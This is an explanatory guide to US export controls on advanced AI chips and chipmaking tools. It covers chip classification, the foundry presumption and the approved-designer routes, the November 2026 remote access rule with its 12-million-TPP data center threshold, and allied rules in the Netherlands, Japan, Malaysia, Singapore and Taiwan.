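The same contract is less of a problem for a customer in Japan, because the H200 and B200 are both 3A090.a chips and the January 2026 line doesn't apply. Sellers of smaller chips there may be more surprised, if they have never needed a license. A data center chip with a TPP of 1,500 is outside 3A090.a and 3A090.b at any density. If its successor has a TPP of 3,000 on a 400-square-millimeter die, its density is 7.5 and it falls under 3A090.a.

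The seller can provisionally classify a chip from the designer's target specifications, using the highest speed the designer expects to advertise. It must classify the chip again when the final data sheet appears, before committing to a delivery date. While the design is still changing, the seller should treat the classification as unknown, and the sales team should not promise delivery to any country where the export rules depend on it.

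### What foundries and packagers must presume

A server maker can usually rely on a public data sheet, but a foundry may have only its customer's word for what a new chip can do, and BIS found that this was not enough. Some contracts forbid the foundry to examine the design file, and it is hard to determine performance from a design file anyway. A customer can also order a modest die and have another company package several of them into a powerful chip. BIS had earlier told foundries to treat a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a red flag, but it later determined that chips with fewer than 50 billion could exceed the 3A090 thresholds.

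In January 2025 BIS introduced a presumption based on facts that factories can check. A foundry or packager that wants to ship a logic chip made with a "16/14 nanometer" or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors, must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is for data centers. Many ordinary phone and car chips are made this way. The presumption applies only to foundries and packagers, so a distributor that later sells the same chip classifies it by its actual performance.

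The 2025 rule gave them three ways to overcome the presumption:

- An "approved" or "authorized" designer states the chip's TPP and performance density in a data sheet or other attestation, and the figures are below the 3A090.a limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packager on BIS's approved list makes the same attestation about the number of transistors.

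For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises from 30 billion to 35 billion for shipments completed in 2027 and to 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. The 2025 text gives no higher limit for 2028, so a company scheduling deliveries that year should plan on 30 billion or ask BIS.

A foundry can estimate a die's transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit in a square millimeter. At 100 million per square millimeter, a 250-square-millimeter die counts as 25 billion and passes. A 350-square-millimeter die counts as 35 billion and fails, although its true total may be lower. In that case, the foundry can use standard design software to count the transistors in the layout file, if its customer allows that. If a package contains two dies, their counts are added together.

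### Approved and authorized designers

Approved designers are companies that US agencies have vetted and BIS has listed by name. The first list had 33, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Alphabet and MediaTek. A company can apply to join unless it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

Authorized status is a temporary alternative for designers that are not on the list. The designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in Country Group A:1 or A:5, which consist largely of US allies and partners, and must have no location or ultimate parent headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. It must also give the foundry information about itself and its chips, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. The foundry also completes a vetting form, and any "yes" answer it can't resolve is a red flag.

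Until the end of 2026, a designer that meets these conditions doesn't need to have applied for approved status. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the cutoff from April 13 to December 31, partly to give BIS more time to process applications. After that date only applicants can be authorized, and their status lasts 180 days from the day they applied. If a designer applies on December 31, its status ends on June 29, 2027, unless BIS has approved it by then. Designers apply by requesting an advisory opinion. BIS expected the extension to bring in 75 more of these requests and 20 more approved designers, so applicants probably can't count on approval.

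### How the November 2026 rule narrowed the routes

According to National Law Review, the remote access rule means foundries and packagers can no longer use either transistor-count route for a designer that is located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5 or in one of the five countries, such as Singapore, to which the rule extended the license requirement. These designers generally need approved or authorized status. Companies with a Chinese parent cannot have either status, so a foundry can no longer clear even a small advanced-process chip for them by counting transistors.

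According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), the change was aimed at Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia that split designs into pieces below the transistor limit and had them made in South Korea or Taiwan. The report adds that the routes had mainly served small and medium-sized designers without approved status. Six of the 24 packagers on BIS's approved list, including Samsung, are South Korean and may lose some of that business. A genuine Singaporean start-up with a 10-billion-transistor chip now faces the same obstacle as a front company, and it can't become authorized if its headquarters are in Singapore. It has to win approved status, or its foundry has to get any license that the presumption triggers.

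According to Holland & Knight, the rule also added a worldwide license requirement for certain 3A090.a chips that foundries and packagers ship for designers who are neither approved nor authorized. A buyer in Germany who orders AI chips from a small designer under a three-year agreement therefore needs to know the designer's status as well as the chip's TPP. If the designer's authorization lapses in mid-2027 and the designer has not been approved, the foundry may need a license for every later batch, even though the chip and the buyer are the same.

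## Deciding whether a shipment or a computing service needs a US license

Once a seller has classified a chip under 3A090.a or 3A090.b, it can work out in four steps whether a shipment needs a US license:

1. Check the destination. For some countries, BIS requires a license whoever the buyer is.
2. Check where the buyer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. A Chinese parent triggers a license requirement in any foreign country.
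3. Check the end use, especially whether the data center will provide computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau.
4. If any of these checks shows a license requirement, look for an exception that covers it.

The seller should finish the first three checks even if the first already shows a license requirement, because an exemption can remove one requirement and leave another in place. For example, a shipment to a US company's data center in Malaysia can be exempt from the destination requirement but still need a license because the data center has a Chinese tenant. The same steps apply to servers classified under 4A090 or a ".z" code. An operator that already has its chips mostly needs the third check, since a new tenant can change the end use even if the chips stay where they are.

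### Destination

For much of the world, including Japan and Germany, the destination alone doesn't trigger a license requirement. The exceptions are as follows.

| Destination | License required for the destination alone? | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Macau and Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except countries that are also in A:5 or A:6 | Yes | No general exemption |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, since November 19, 2026 | Recipients with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, if the supplier files monthly reports |
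| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Deals in which the ultimate consignee and every end user are on BIS's approved list |

Groups D:1 and D:4 cover countries that raise national security and missile concerns, while A:5 and A:6 consist of closer US partners. In May 2025, D:1 and D:4 included most of the Middle East, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

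BIS added the five countries in the second row because it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The license requirement covers shipments to these countries and transfers within them, so a Malaysian operator that sells its servers to another Malaysian company also needs a license. BIS decides applications case by case and considers how well each country enforces its own export controls and works with BIS. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

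The exemption for US companies depends on paperwork. The supplier must report each month's transactions to BIS by the first business day of the next month, so a shipment on December 31, 2026, has to be in a report by Monday, January 4. National Law Review lists what the report must contain:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
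- the full ECCN, down to the paragraph
- the product name and stock number, the TPP and the quantity
- the date of the transaction

According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the recipient must file the report, but Morrison Foerster and WilmerHale both say the supplier must. The exemption doesn't apply without the report, so a supplier shouldn't leave it to its customer.

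A local operator that buys servers to rent to an American tenant probably can't use the exemption, because BIS describes it as covering chips destined for US-headquartered companies, and a tenant receives no chips. The exemption also may not last through a long agreement. The recipient may come under a foreign parent, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the president recently commented on possibly restricting data centers that US companies run abroad.

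### The United Arab Emirates

Holland & Knight includes the United Arab Emirates (UAE) among the destinations for which the remote access rule created a new license requirement. WilmerHale, Morrison Foerster, National Law Review and BIS's own summary of the rule list only the other five countries.

In practice, advanced chips for the UAE needed a license both before and after November 2026, unless only approved parties would receive and use them. BIS set this out in a July 2026 rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration Regulations* (Federal Register, 2026). The rule moved the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5. This would normally have ended the destination-based license requirement for advanced chips, but BIS kept the requirement, with an exception for approved parties.

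The accounts probably differ because of how BIS drafted the two rules. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains that the July rule wrote the exception into the regulations only for 3A090.b chips. For the more powerful 3A090.a chips, BIS relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, which was still in the regulations. BIS said in the July rule's introduction that it would keep enforcing that requirement in the UAE, except for approved parties. Once the November rule removed the worldwide requirement, BIS needed a separate provision for the UAE, which Holland & Knight seems to be describing.

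The approved list includes:

- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries
- two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, for a limited time

The ultimate consignee (the company that finally receives the goods) and all end users must be on the list, but purchasers and middlemen need not be. An American cloud company that isn't on the list therefore needs a license to receive H200s in Abu Dhabi but not in Malaysia.

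G42's and Core42's approvals expire on April 6, 2027, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*. To stay on the list, they must become "U.S. companies" or get approval through an advisory opinion. A seller with quarterly deliveries to G42 through 2028 can therefore count on only one or two deliveries before it may need a license.

### Headquarters of the buyer and its parent

Next, the seller finds out where the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. If either headquarters is in a D:5 country or Macau, the seller needs a license for any destination outside the United States.

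The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed this in its May 2026 *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, after the requirement's move within the EAR had confused exporters. According to the guidance, the requirement began on November 17, 2023, as an end-user control in § 744.23. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips into § 742.6, where it became part of the worldwide requirement that BIS later decided not to enforce.

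On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, added to the confusion by finding that BIS's non-enforcement announcement was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. The policy therefore could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress (Holland & Knight, 2026). The finding had little practical effect because the office cannot make BIS enforce anything.

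Until further notice, the guidance did not require bona fide data center operators that already had such chips to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of them. This relief covers only the effects of the guidance, so an operator can't rely on it to avoid the remote access rule.

### The data center end-use control

The third check used to be short for most commercial buyers, but it now includes § 744.24 of the EAR, the main part of the remote access rule. A supplier needs a license if it knows, at the time of the transaction, that an item is going to a data center that provides or will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered there.

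The control covers 3A090 chips, 4A090 computers, the related ".z" items, and associated software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. It applies to data centers in any foreign country, including close allies. WilmerHale notes that it makes no exception for facilities that American companies run abroad. According to National Law Review, it does not cover data centers in the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported.

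The threshold applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use, not to the size of the data center. An operator with 50,000 H200s can rent 700 of them to a Chinese company and stay below the threshold. Once restricted companies can use more than that, the wording covers any controlled item going to the data center. A supplier delivering one more rack for a German tenant would then seem to need a license if it knows about the Chinese tenant.

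National Law Review's figures show how little hardware it takes to exceed 12 million.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

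The AI Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance for each customer was 26.9 million TPP, more than twice the new threshold. Because the threshold is a fixed amount of TPP, a tenant can also exceed it by upgrading its chips. A Chinese tenant with 300 H200s has about 4.7 million TPP, but if its contract entitles it to 300 B300s instead in the second year, it will have 16.2 million, which is above the threshold.

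Aggregate TPP is a sum over chips, not hours, so a tenant that rents 800 H200s for one week appears to count the same as one that rents them for three years.

### Linked data centers

An operator can't avoid the control by spreading a tenant's computing across several buildings. BIS adds together the computing power at "linked data centers," facilities connected by physical or digital networks so that they can work as one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the definition refers to sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data.

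Suppose that a Chinese-owned tenant rents 500 H200s in Tokyo and 300 in Osaka from the same Japanese operator:

- Tokyo: 500 × 15,832 = 7,916,000
- Osaka: 300 × 15,832 = 4,749,600
- Both sites: 12,665,600

The two sites together exceed the 12 million threshold, though neither does alone. If the sites are linked, a supplier that knows about the tenant needs a license to ship more servers to either one. If they are separate, the supplier doesn't need a license on this ground. The tenant could get below the threshold by giving up 43 chips.

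An internet connection alone shouldn't link two data centers, because the definition requires them to operate together. But cloud companies commonly move work between sites to balance the load, which the definition does describe. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to restricted customers from the rest.

### Several restricted tenants

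BIS did not make clear whether an operator must add together the computing power it provides to unrelated restricted customers. For example, if two Chinese companies with no common owner each rent 400 H200s in the same building, each has about 6.3 million TPP, and together they have about 12.7 million.

The wording of the rule gives some support both to a single total for all companies and to a separate total for each. Section 744.24, as National Law Review quotes it, refers to access for "companies," which suggests a single total. In the introduction, BIS describes computing power provided to "an entity," which suggests separate totals. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer conclude that the rule does not clearly resolve the question, and advise companies to document the method they use.

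Until BIS answers, it is safer to count all restricted tenants together. An operator that counts them separately could turn out to have needed a license since November 2026, while counting them together risks only an unnecessary application. Separate totals would also make it easy to avoid the control by dividing a contract among several Chinese companies.

### Indirect access through other companies

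The words "to or for" extend the control beyond an operator's direct tenants. According to BIS, it also applies when a tenant from an unrestricted country uses the computing power to:

- train AI models for a D:5 company
- take part in training such models
- provide AI models to a D:5 company

The last of these could be very broad. Suppose a Korean developer rents 1,000 H200s in Japan and sells access to its finished model to customers around the world, including a retailer in Shanghai. The developer is providing a model to a D:5 company, and its rental exceeds the threshold, so one small customer could bring the whole rental under the control. That would be an odd result, and an operator could argue that only the computing power used for the retailer counts, but the rule gives no method for calculating that share.

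Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that existing contracts may not give operators a right to this kind of information. An operator may need to amend its agreements with tenants, and the tenants may need to amend theirs with their customers.

### When the use changes after delivery

A shipment that needed no license can lead to a license requirement later, because a new use of the installed servers can count as an in-country transfer.

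In the Tokyo example, suppose the tenant rents only the 500 chips at first. The supplier has no reason to expect more, so it delivers without a license. A year later the operator offers the tenant another 300 chips at the linked site in Osaka. The operator needs a license before it provides them. The supplier did nothing wrong when it delivered, but if it learns of the new arrangement, it needs a license for any further servers. A license requirement can also arise without any new chips if a Chinese group buys an existing tenant.

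Data centers that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue.

### What the supplier must ask and what it must tell

A supplier must be able to give BIS the information it obtains about a data center's customer checks. These checks must cover direct and indirect ownership and control, to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spinoffs.

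The rule's wording on data centers that don't answer combines the two readings lawyers have given. As quoted in National Law Review, the rule treats a refusal as a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" unless the supplier resolves it first.

When a supplier ships without a license, it must also notify the recipient. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives three points that the notice must cover:

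- Using the items in a data center that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for restricted companies requires BIS's authorization.
- Whoever makes that change of use, such as the data center operator, must obtain the authorization.
- That party must also follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance.

The supplier has to keep a record of the notice. The duty applies to any unlicensed shipment of these items since November 19, 2026, so a supplier with 12 quarterly deliveries should send 12 notices. A server maker that resells the chips has to give its own notice to the next recipient. These notices will make it hard for an operator to claim later that it didn't know about the control.

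### Foreign-made systems with American chips inside

The de minimis rules normally exempt goods with little US content. A company that reexports or transfers a foreign-made product can't rely on these rules if there is knowledge that someone will use the American chips inside it for a restricted data center.

The knowledge can arise at any point in the chain, from the product's development to its use. Legal 500 compares this to the "see-through" treatment of parts under US arms export rules, in which a controlled part remains controlled inside a larger product. For example, an integrator in Europe might build US-origin AI servers into a large prefabricated data center with power and cooling equipment. The servers could be a modest share of the total price, but the integrator would still need a license if it knew that a Chinese tenant would rent more than the threshold.

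### Commercial recommender systems

No license is needed under § 744.24 if the data center provides the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system." BIS defines this as a tool exclusively designed and used to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content based on users' behavior, their past transactions or the features of the items. Online retailers and social media companies use such tools, which BIS says do not pose the same threat to national security.

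Anyone relying on the exemption must send BIS a report that names the restricted company, states the aggregate TPP provided and describes the checks performed.

The exemption excludes any system that generates new text, images, audio, video or software, and any system that incorporates a model that does. A Chinese retailer could rent 2,000 H200s to decide which shoes to show each shopper, but the exemption would no longer apply if the same system also wrote the product descriptions. A ranking tool that used a chatbot's underlying model to interpret searches would also seem to be excluded. An operator can't easily see what a tenant runs on its chips, so it needs the tenant's written commitment to stay within the exemption and some way to check that the tenant does.

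### License exceptions

If a license is required, the seller checks for a license exception, but few are available for these transactions. Section 744.24 allows none unless BIS provides otherwise. For the five newly covered countries, National Law Review reports that most exceptions are unavailable. License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which mainly helps companies that make or assemble chips and servers, and several other exceptions still apply in some circumstances. For buyers headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, BIS's May 2026 guidance refers sellers to the short list of exceptions in § 740.2(a)(9)(ii).

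A seller should also check that the license exception it used last year still exists. The remote access rule removed two exceptions that the AI Diffusion Rule had created, Artificial Intelligence Authorization and Low Processing Performance. It also ended a program that let BIS approve data centers in advance, although the general program for validated end users remains.

### The older control and the words "for an entity"

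BIS says the older control in § 744.23(a)(3) already covered some remote use. That control requires a license for advanced chips that are "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. In the introduction to the remote access rule, BIS says the control "has never been limited only to" companies that receive or use the hardware themselves. BIS reads it as also covering chips exported on behalf of such an entity, including when the entity remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power.

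On this reading, the older control has no minimum size, so it can apply where § 744.24 does not. Each hypothetical data center in the table is outside the United States, contains only H200s, and has one Chinese-owned tenant.

| Chips in the data center | Chips the tenant rents | Tenant's share | Tenant's aggregate TPP | § 744.24 | § 744.23(a)(3), as BIS reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 | 67% | 6.3 million | No license | License |
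| 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 7.9 million | No license | No license |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 15.8 million | License | No license |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 75% | 23.7 million | License | License |

The exemption for recommender systems is part of § 744.24. An operator that rents most of a small data center to a Chinese retailer should therefore ask BIS whether the older control still applies.

BIS's reading matters most for exports between November 2023 and November 2026. National Law Review mocks the idea that this reading had been in the rule for years, noting that the 2023 rule didn't expressly say that "for an entity" included delivering computing power as a service. The text of § 744.23(a)(3) that Holland & Knight quotes doesn't contain a 50% test either.

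Critics also cite BIS's earlier advice that computing services fall outside the EAR. BIS's reason, as WilmerHale quotes it, was that the provider ships or transmits nothing to the user. In May 2025 BIS addressed data centers that train AI models for Chinese companies, and called this a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. BIS did not add that a license was already required whenever the Chinese company was the main user, though it would have been natural to do so. The May 2026 guidance on subsidiaries, which concerned the same license requirement, did not mention renting.

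WilmerHale reports that BIS had also advocated for the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would give BIS this power by amending the Export Control Reform Act to cover remote access. Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. It has not become law and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wants tighter controls, supported the bill in June, arguing that BIS had no authority to require a license when foreign companies use American chips remotely.

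None of this proves that BIS is wrong. The earlier advice concerned whether a cloud provider exports anything to its customer, but a company that ships servers to a data center is plainly exporting something, and BIS has long restricted exports based on how the buyer will use them. The word "for" can also reasonably mean more than "to." And an agency may support a bill to remove doubt about a power it thinks it already has.

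BIS's case is therefore strongest for new shipments, where a supplier moves hardware and knows who will use it. It is weaker when a data center continues a service it was already providing. WilmerHale observes that BIS did not identify which prohibition such an operator would violate by continuing without a license. BIS's case is weakest for deals made before November 2026, since a company could argue that it had no fair notice of the 50% test.

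A supplier planning future deliveries still has little reason to rely on the narrower reading. BIS decides the supplier's license applications, and has warned that foreign companies involved in evasion may face Entity List designations or temporary export bans. Operators with older contracts have a harder decision about whether to make the voluntary disclosures BIS has asked for.

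## Checking other governments' rules, including those on chipmaking tools

A US license covers only US law. If a Taiwanese company ships AI servers to Jakarta through a Malaysian port, Taiwan may require an export permit and Malaysia a transshipment permit, while the United States requires a license because the chips inside are still subject to the EAR. Each government keeps its own lists of goods and companies and changes them on its own schedule. The seller therefore has to check the rules of every country on the route before each delivery, even if US rules haven't changed.

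Chipmaking tools raise a harder version of the same problem. Companies that buy AI servers rarely buy these tools, but their suppliers depend on them. A rule that stops a memory chip plant from getting spare parts can delay a server order months later.

### How US, Dutch and Japanese tool controls differ

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan make most of the world's advanced chipmaking tools. All three restrict sales to China, but their rules differ.

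| Country | Main toolmakers | What the controls cover | Servicing of advanced plants in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | Listed tools, and many other items bound for advanced chip plants | Prohibited |
| Netherlands | ASML | The most advanced lithography machines and some older models | Allowed |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron, Nikon | 23 types of tool, since July 2023 | Allowed |

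The last column shows the biggest difference. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the Netherlands and Japan let their companies service machines in Chinese plants even if they can no longer sell those machines there. A Tokyo Electron engineer can therefore repair etching tools in an advanced Chinese plant where an American engineer can't.

The sales rules also differ by model. ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) recounts that the Dutch government, under US pressure, blocked the first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019. Chinese chipmakers turned to older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026. They can make advanced chips,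 including Huawei's Ascend AI chips, on these machines by exposing each wafer several times, but this costs more and produces more waste.

The Netherlands now requires licenses for some immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the wafer. It still lets ASML sell others. In late 2025, heise online's *Lithography systems* named the NXT:1980Di as a model ASML could still sell. A toolmaker therefore has to check the exact model number against each country's list.

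### Why tools are a harder long-term problem than chips

A chip usually works for years without help from its maker, so export controls on chips mostly concern delivery and use. But a lithography machine needs spare parts, software updates and visits from the maker's engineers for as long as it runs. Selling one machine therefore commits a toolmaker to years of further exports, and a new rule can block any of them.

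This dependence is why some people in Washington want to restrict servicing. FDD Action argues that ending servicing could make the machines behind Huawei's chips obsolete within a few years. Critics cited by IO+ reply that Chinese companies could take apart and copy the machines they already have, thought to number more than 300. Experience so far doesn't settle the question. Advanced Chinese plants kept running after American toolmakers stopped servicing them, but ASML and Tokyo Electron were still maintaining their own machines there.

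A toolmaker may also have to account for a machine long after selling it. In June 2026, Verdict's *ASML asserts compliance with China export controls on EUV machines* reported that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had asked ASML executives whether an EUV machine might have reached China. ASML denied shipping any there, and the Commerce Department did not comment on whether it had evidence. Lutnick asked even though an EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and is much easier to track than a chip.

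### How much ASML sells to China

ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its net sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*. In 2025, China accounted for about €9.5 billion of ASML's total sales of about €32.7 billion. In July, ASML (2026) forecast total sales of €43 billion to €45 billion for 2026, and 20% of that is €8.6 billion to €9 billion. ASML's sales to China would therefore fall by 5% to 10%. China's share is falling faster than that mainly because ASML's sales elsewhere are growing.

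Figures for a single quarter can mislead. TrendForce gives China's share as 42% in the third quarter of 2025, up from 27% the quarter before. According to CNews' *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем* (2026), the share was 19% in the first quarter of 2026 and 14% in the second. If the 20% figure for the whole year is right, China's share must rise in the second half.

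Only a small part of this money comes from servicing. IO+ estimates that tighter US rules could cost ASML $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year in service revenue, and up to $9 billion in total sales. But a customer that can't count on repairs has less reason to buy a new machine, so a limit on servicing could also reduce ASML's machine sales.

ASML chief executive Christophe Fouquet said in October that plants under construction in China should support demand there in 2027 and beyond, according to Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, an article in China's state-run Global Times. Chief financial officer Roger Dassen said that tighter US rules would speed up China's development of competing technology. ASML has an obvious interest in that argument, but neither it nor FDD Action's forecast of obsolescence has been tested.

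### How Samsung and SK Hynix moved to annual licenses

Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two big memory makers, run plants in China that use American tools. When the United States restricted such tools in October 2022, it spared foreign-owned plants. Samsung, SK Hynix and Taiwan's TSMC later held a standing authorization, called validated end-user status, so their suppliers didn't need a license for each shipment.

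In 2025 the Commerce Department called this arrangement a "Biden-era loophole" and revoked it, effective at the end of that year. Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China* reports that both Korean companies received annual licenses for 2026. These licenses let suppliers ship certain equipment and technology up to set quantities, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The department said it did not intend to license upgrades or expansion.

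Yearly renewal makes a factory harder to plan. The company has to estimate a year's worth of parts in advance, and if more pumps fail than it expected, it may reach its limit before December. Tools can also take longer to arrive than a license lasts. A plant that orders a machine in October 2026 for delivery 14 months later is relying on a 2027 license it doesn't yet have.

The renewal can come late. In early November 2026, SK Hynix was still negotiating its 2027 license to maintain its plant in Dalian, which makes NAND, the memory that data centers use for storage. It was also seeking permission to fill empty space there with more American equipment. Executives from its US subsidiary, Solidigm, had met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times since late August. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler still opposed sending tools to upgrade or expand the plant, though the department had not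 formally refused.

The delay affects plans outside China too. Solidigm wants to spend about $45 billion on two plants in New York, and SK Hynix argues that more production in Dalian would help pay for them. Wang (2026), in *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan*, notes that a US tax incentive for the New York project expires at the end of the year. Even if the Commerce Department gives its approval, the Treasury Department would also have to waive its own restrictions on investment in China, and it is waiting to see what Commerce does.

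Samsung and SK Hynix are increasing spending on equipment for their Chinese NAND plants through 2027, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026). Buying early makes sense for a company that may be unable to buy later, although strong demand for memory would explain some of the increase anyway. A server maker that depends on these plants should ask when the current license ends and how much of the plants' stock is held outside China.

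### What the MATCH Act would require of allied suppliers

The MATCH Act, which will probably become law as part of the annual defense bill, would press the Netherlands and Japan to adopt controls as strict as those of the United States. If they don't, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies.

*Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* (Tom's Hardware) describes the House version from April 2026. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026) proposed a revised text in June that differs from the April version in ways that matter to a toolmaker.

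| Provision | House bill, April 2026 | Proposed amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 240 days, and up to 60 more with a waiver |
| Who is covered | Five named companies: SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei | Advanced chip plants in China, certain companies already under US restrictions, and Chinese toolmakers |
| New exports to them | Denied | Presumed denied |
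| Servicing | Denied | License required |

The final version may differ again. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that negotiators softened the servicing provision, so toolmakers would need US permission instead of facing an outright ban. How much this helps ASML depends on how the government treats applications. The June text would have officials certify that they review servicing applications under "the same standard," right after a clause that sets a presumption of denial for exports. If "the same standard" refers to that presumption, ASML could apply for a license but would usually not get one.

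The June text defines servicing broadly, to include installation, repair, software updates, training, remote troubleshooting and even passing on good maintenance practices. A Dutch engineer who advises a Chinese plant by video call would need a license.

It would also be hard to design a tool that escapes US jurisdiction. The text covers foreign-made items with any controlled US content. It also covers items containing chips that were presumably made with American technology, software or equipment, and nearly every modern machine contains such chips. ASML would have little chance of avoiding this because it makes the light sources for its DUV machines in San Diego.

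If the president signed the June version on December 20, 2026, the allies' deadline would fall on August 17, 2027, or October 16 with the full waiver. BIS would then send is-informed letters to the heads of foreign toolmakers. If a country later adopted matching controls, the US government could lift its own rules for that country's exports. It would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the country had weakened its controls. US jurisdiction over a toolmaker's product could therefore begin, end and begin again within a single service agreement.

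ChinaTalk stresses that no president could undo such controls alone, but the June text would expire after five years. It also exempts existing plants in China that belong to companies based elsewhere. Samsung's and SK Hynix's existing plants would therefore be protected from the new controls, though they would still need the annual licenses. A new plant would not qualify, and an exempt plant would lose its protection if its owner sold it to a Chinese company.

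*Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government considers the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. A week later, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing that the government was focused on preventing the bill's passage. If the Netherlands refuses to match the US rules, ASML could hold a valid Dutch license for work that US law forbids.

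### Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan

Finished chips usually pass through several places on the way to a data center. Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan each apply their own rules to this trade, in addition to the US license requirement that now covers shipments to Malaysia and Singapore.

**Malaysia** has required a Strategic Trade Permit since July 14, 2025, to export or transship high-performance AI chips of US origin or move them through the country. Under a catch-all provision in its trade law, anyone who knows or reasonably suspects that goods not on its control list will be misused must also tell the authorities at least 30 days before shipping them.

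The permit covers chips that leave Malaysia, so it also affects operators who plan to keep theirs. If a data center operator in Johor sends 40 faulty servers to Taiwan for repair, the shipment is an export from Malaysia, even though the operator still owns the servers and wants them back. An operator with a three-year maintenance plan should find out how to get the permit before the first server fails.

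Malaysian and US deadlines can also conflict. Under the remote access rule's savings clause, servers already on their way to Indonesia on November 19, 2026, had 30 days to arrive. If they were due to change ships in Malaysia and the exporter gave its 30-day notice there only on November 19, they could not leave Malaysia before December 19 and would miss the US deadline for reaching Jakarta.

**Singapore's** government said in 2025 that it has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expects companies to take them into account. But it enforces its own laws on strategic goods and against false declarations. A company that names a false end user for a server can therefore commit an offense in Singapore even if Singapore would have allowed the shipment. Singapore's authorities are investigating possible false declarations in server purchases.

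Singapore's ministries responded to the remote access rule within hours. As Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, they said they were talking to affected companies and US officials, and exploring ways to secure "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. They also said they do not condone companies that use a Singapore base to get around other countries' export controls. The talks could change the US license terms for local operators, so a seller with deliveries to Singapore through 2028 can't count on today's terms lasting.

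Governments investigating the same company may not share its answers with each other. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said that US law enforcement agencies did little to help its investigation despite repeated requests. A company under investigation in both countries should expect to deal with each separately.

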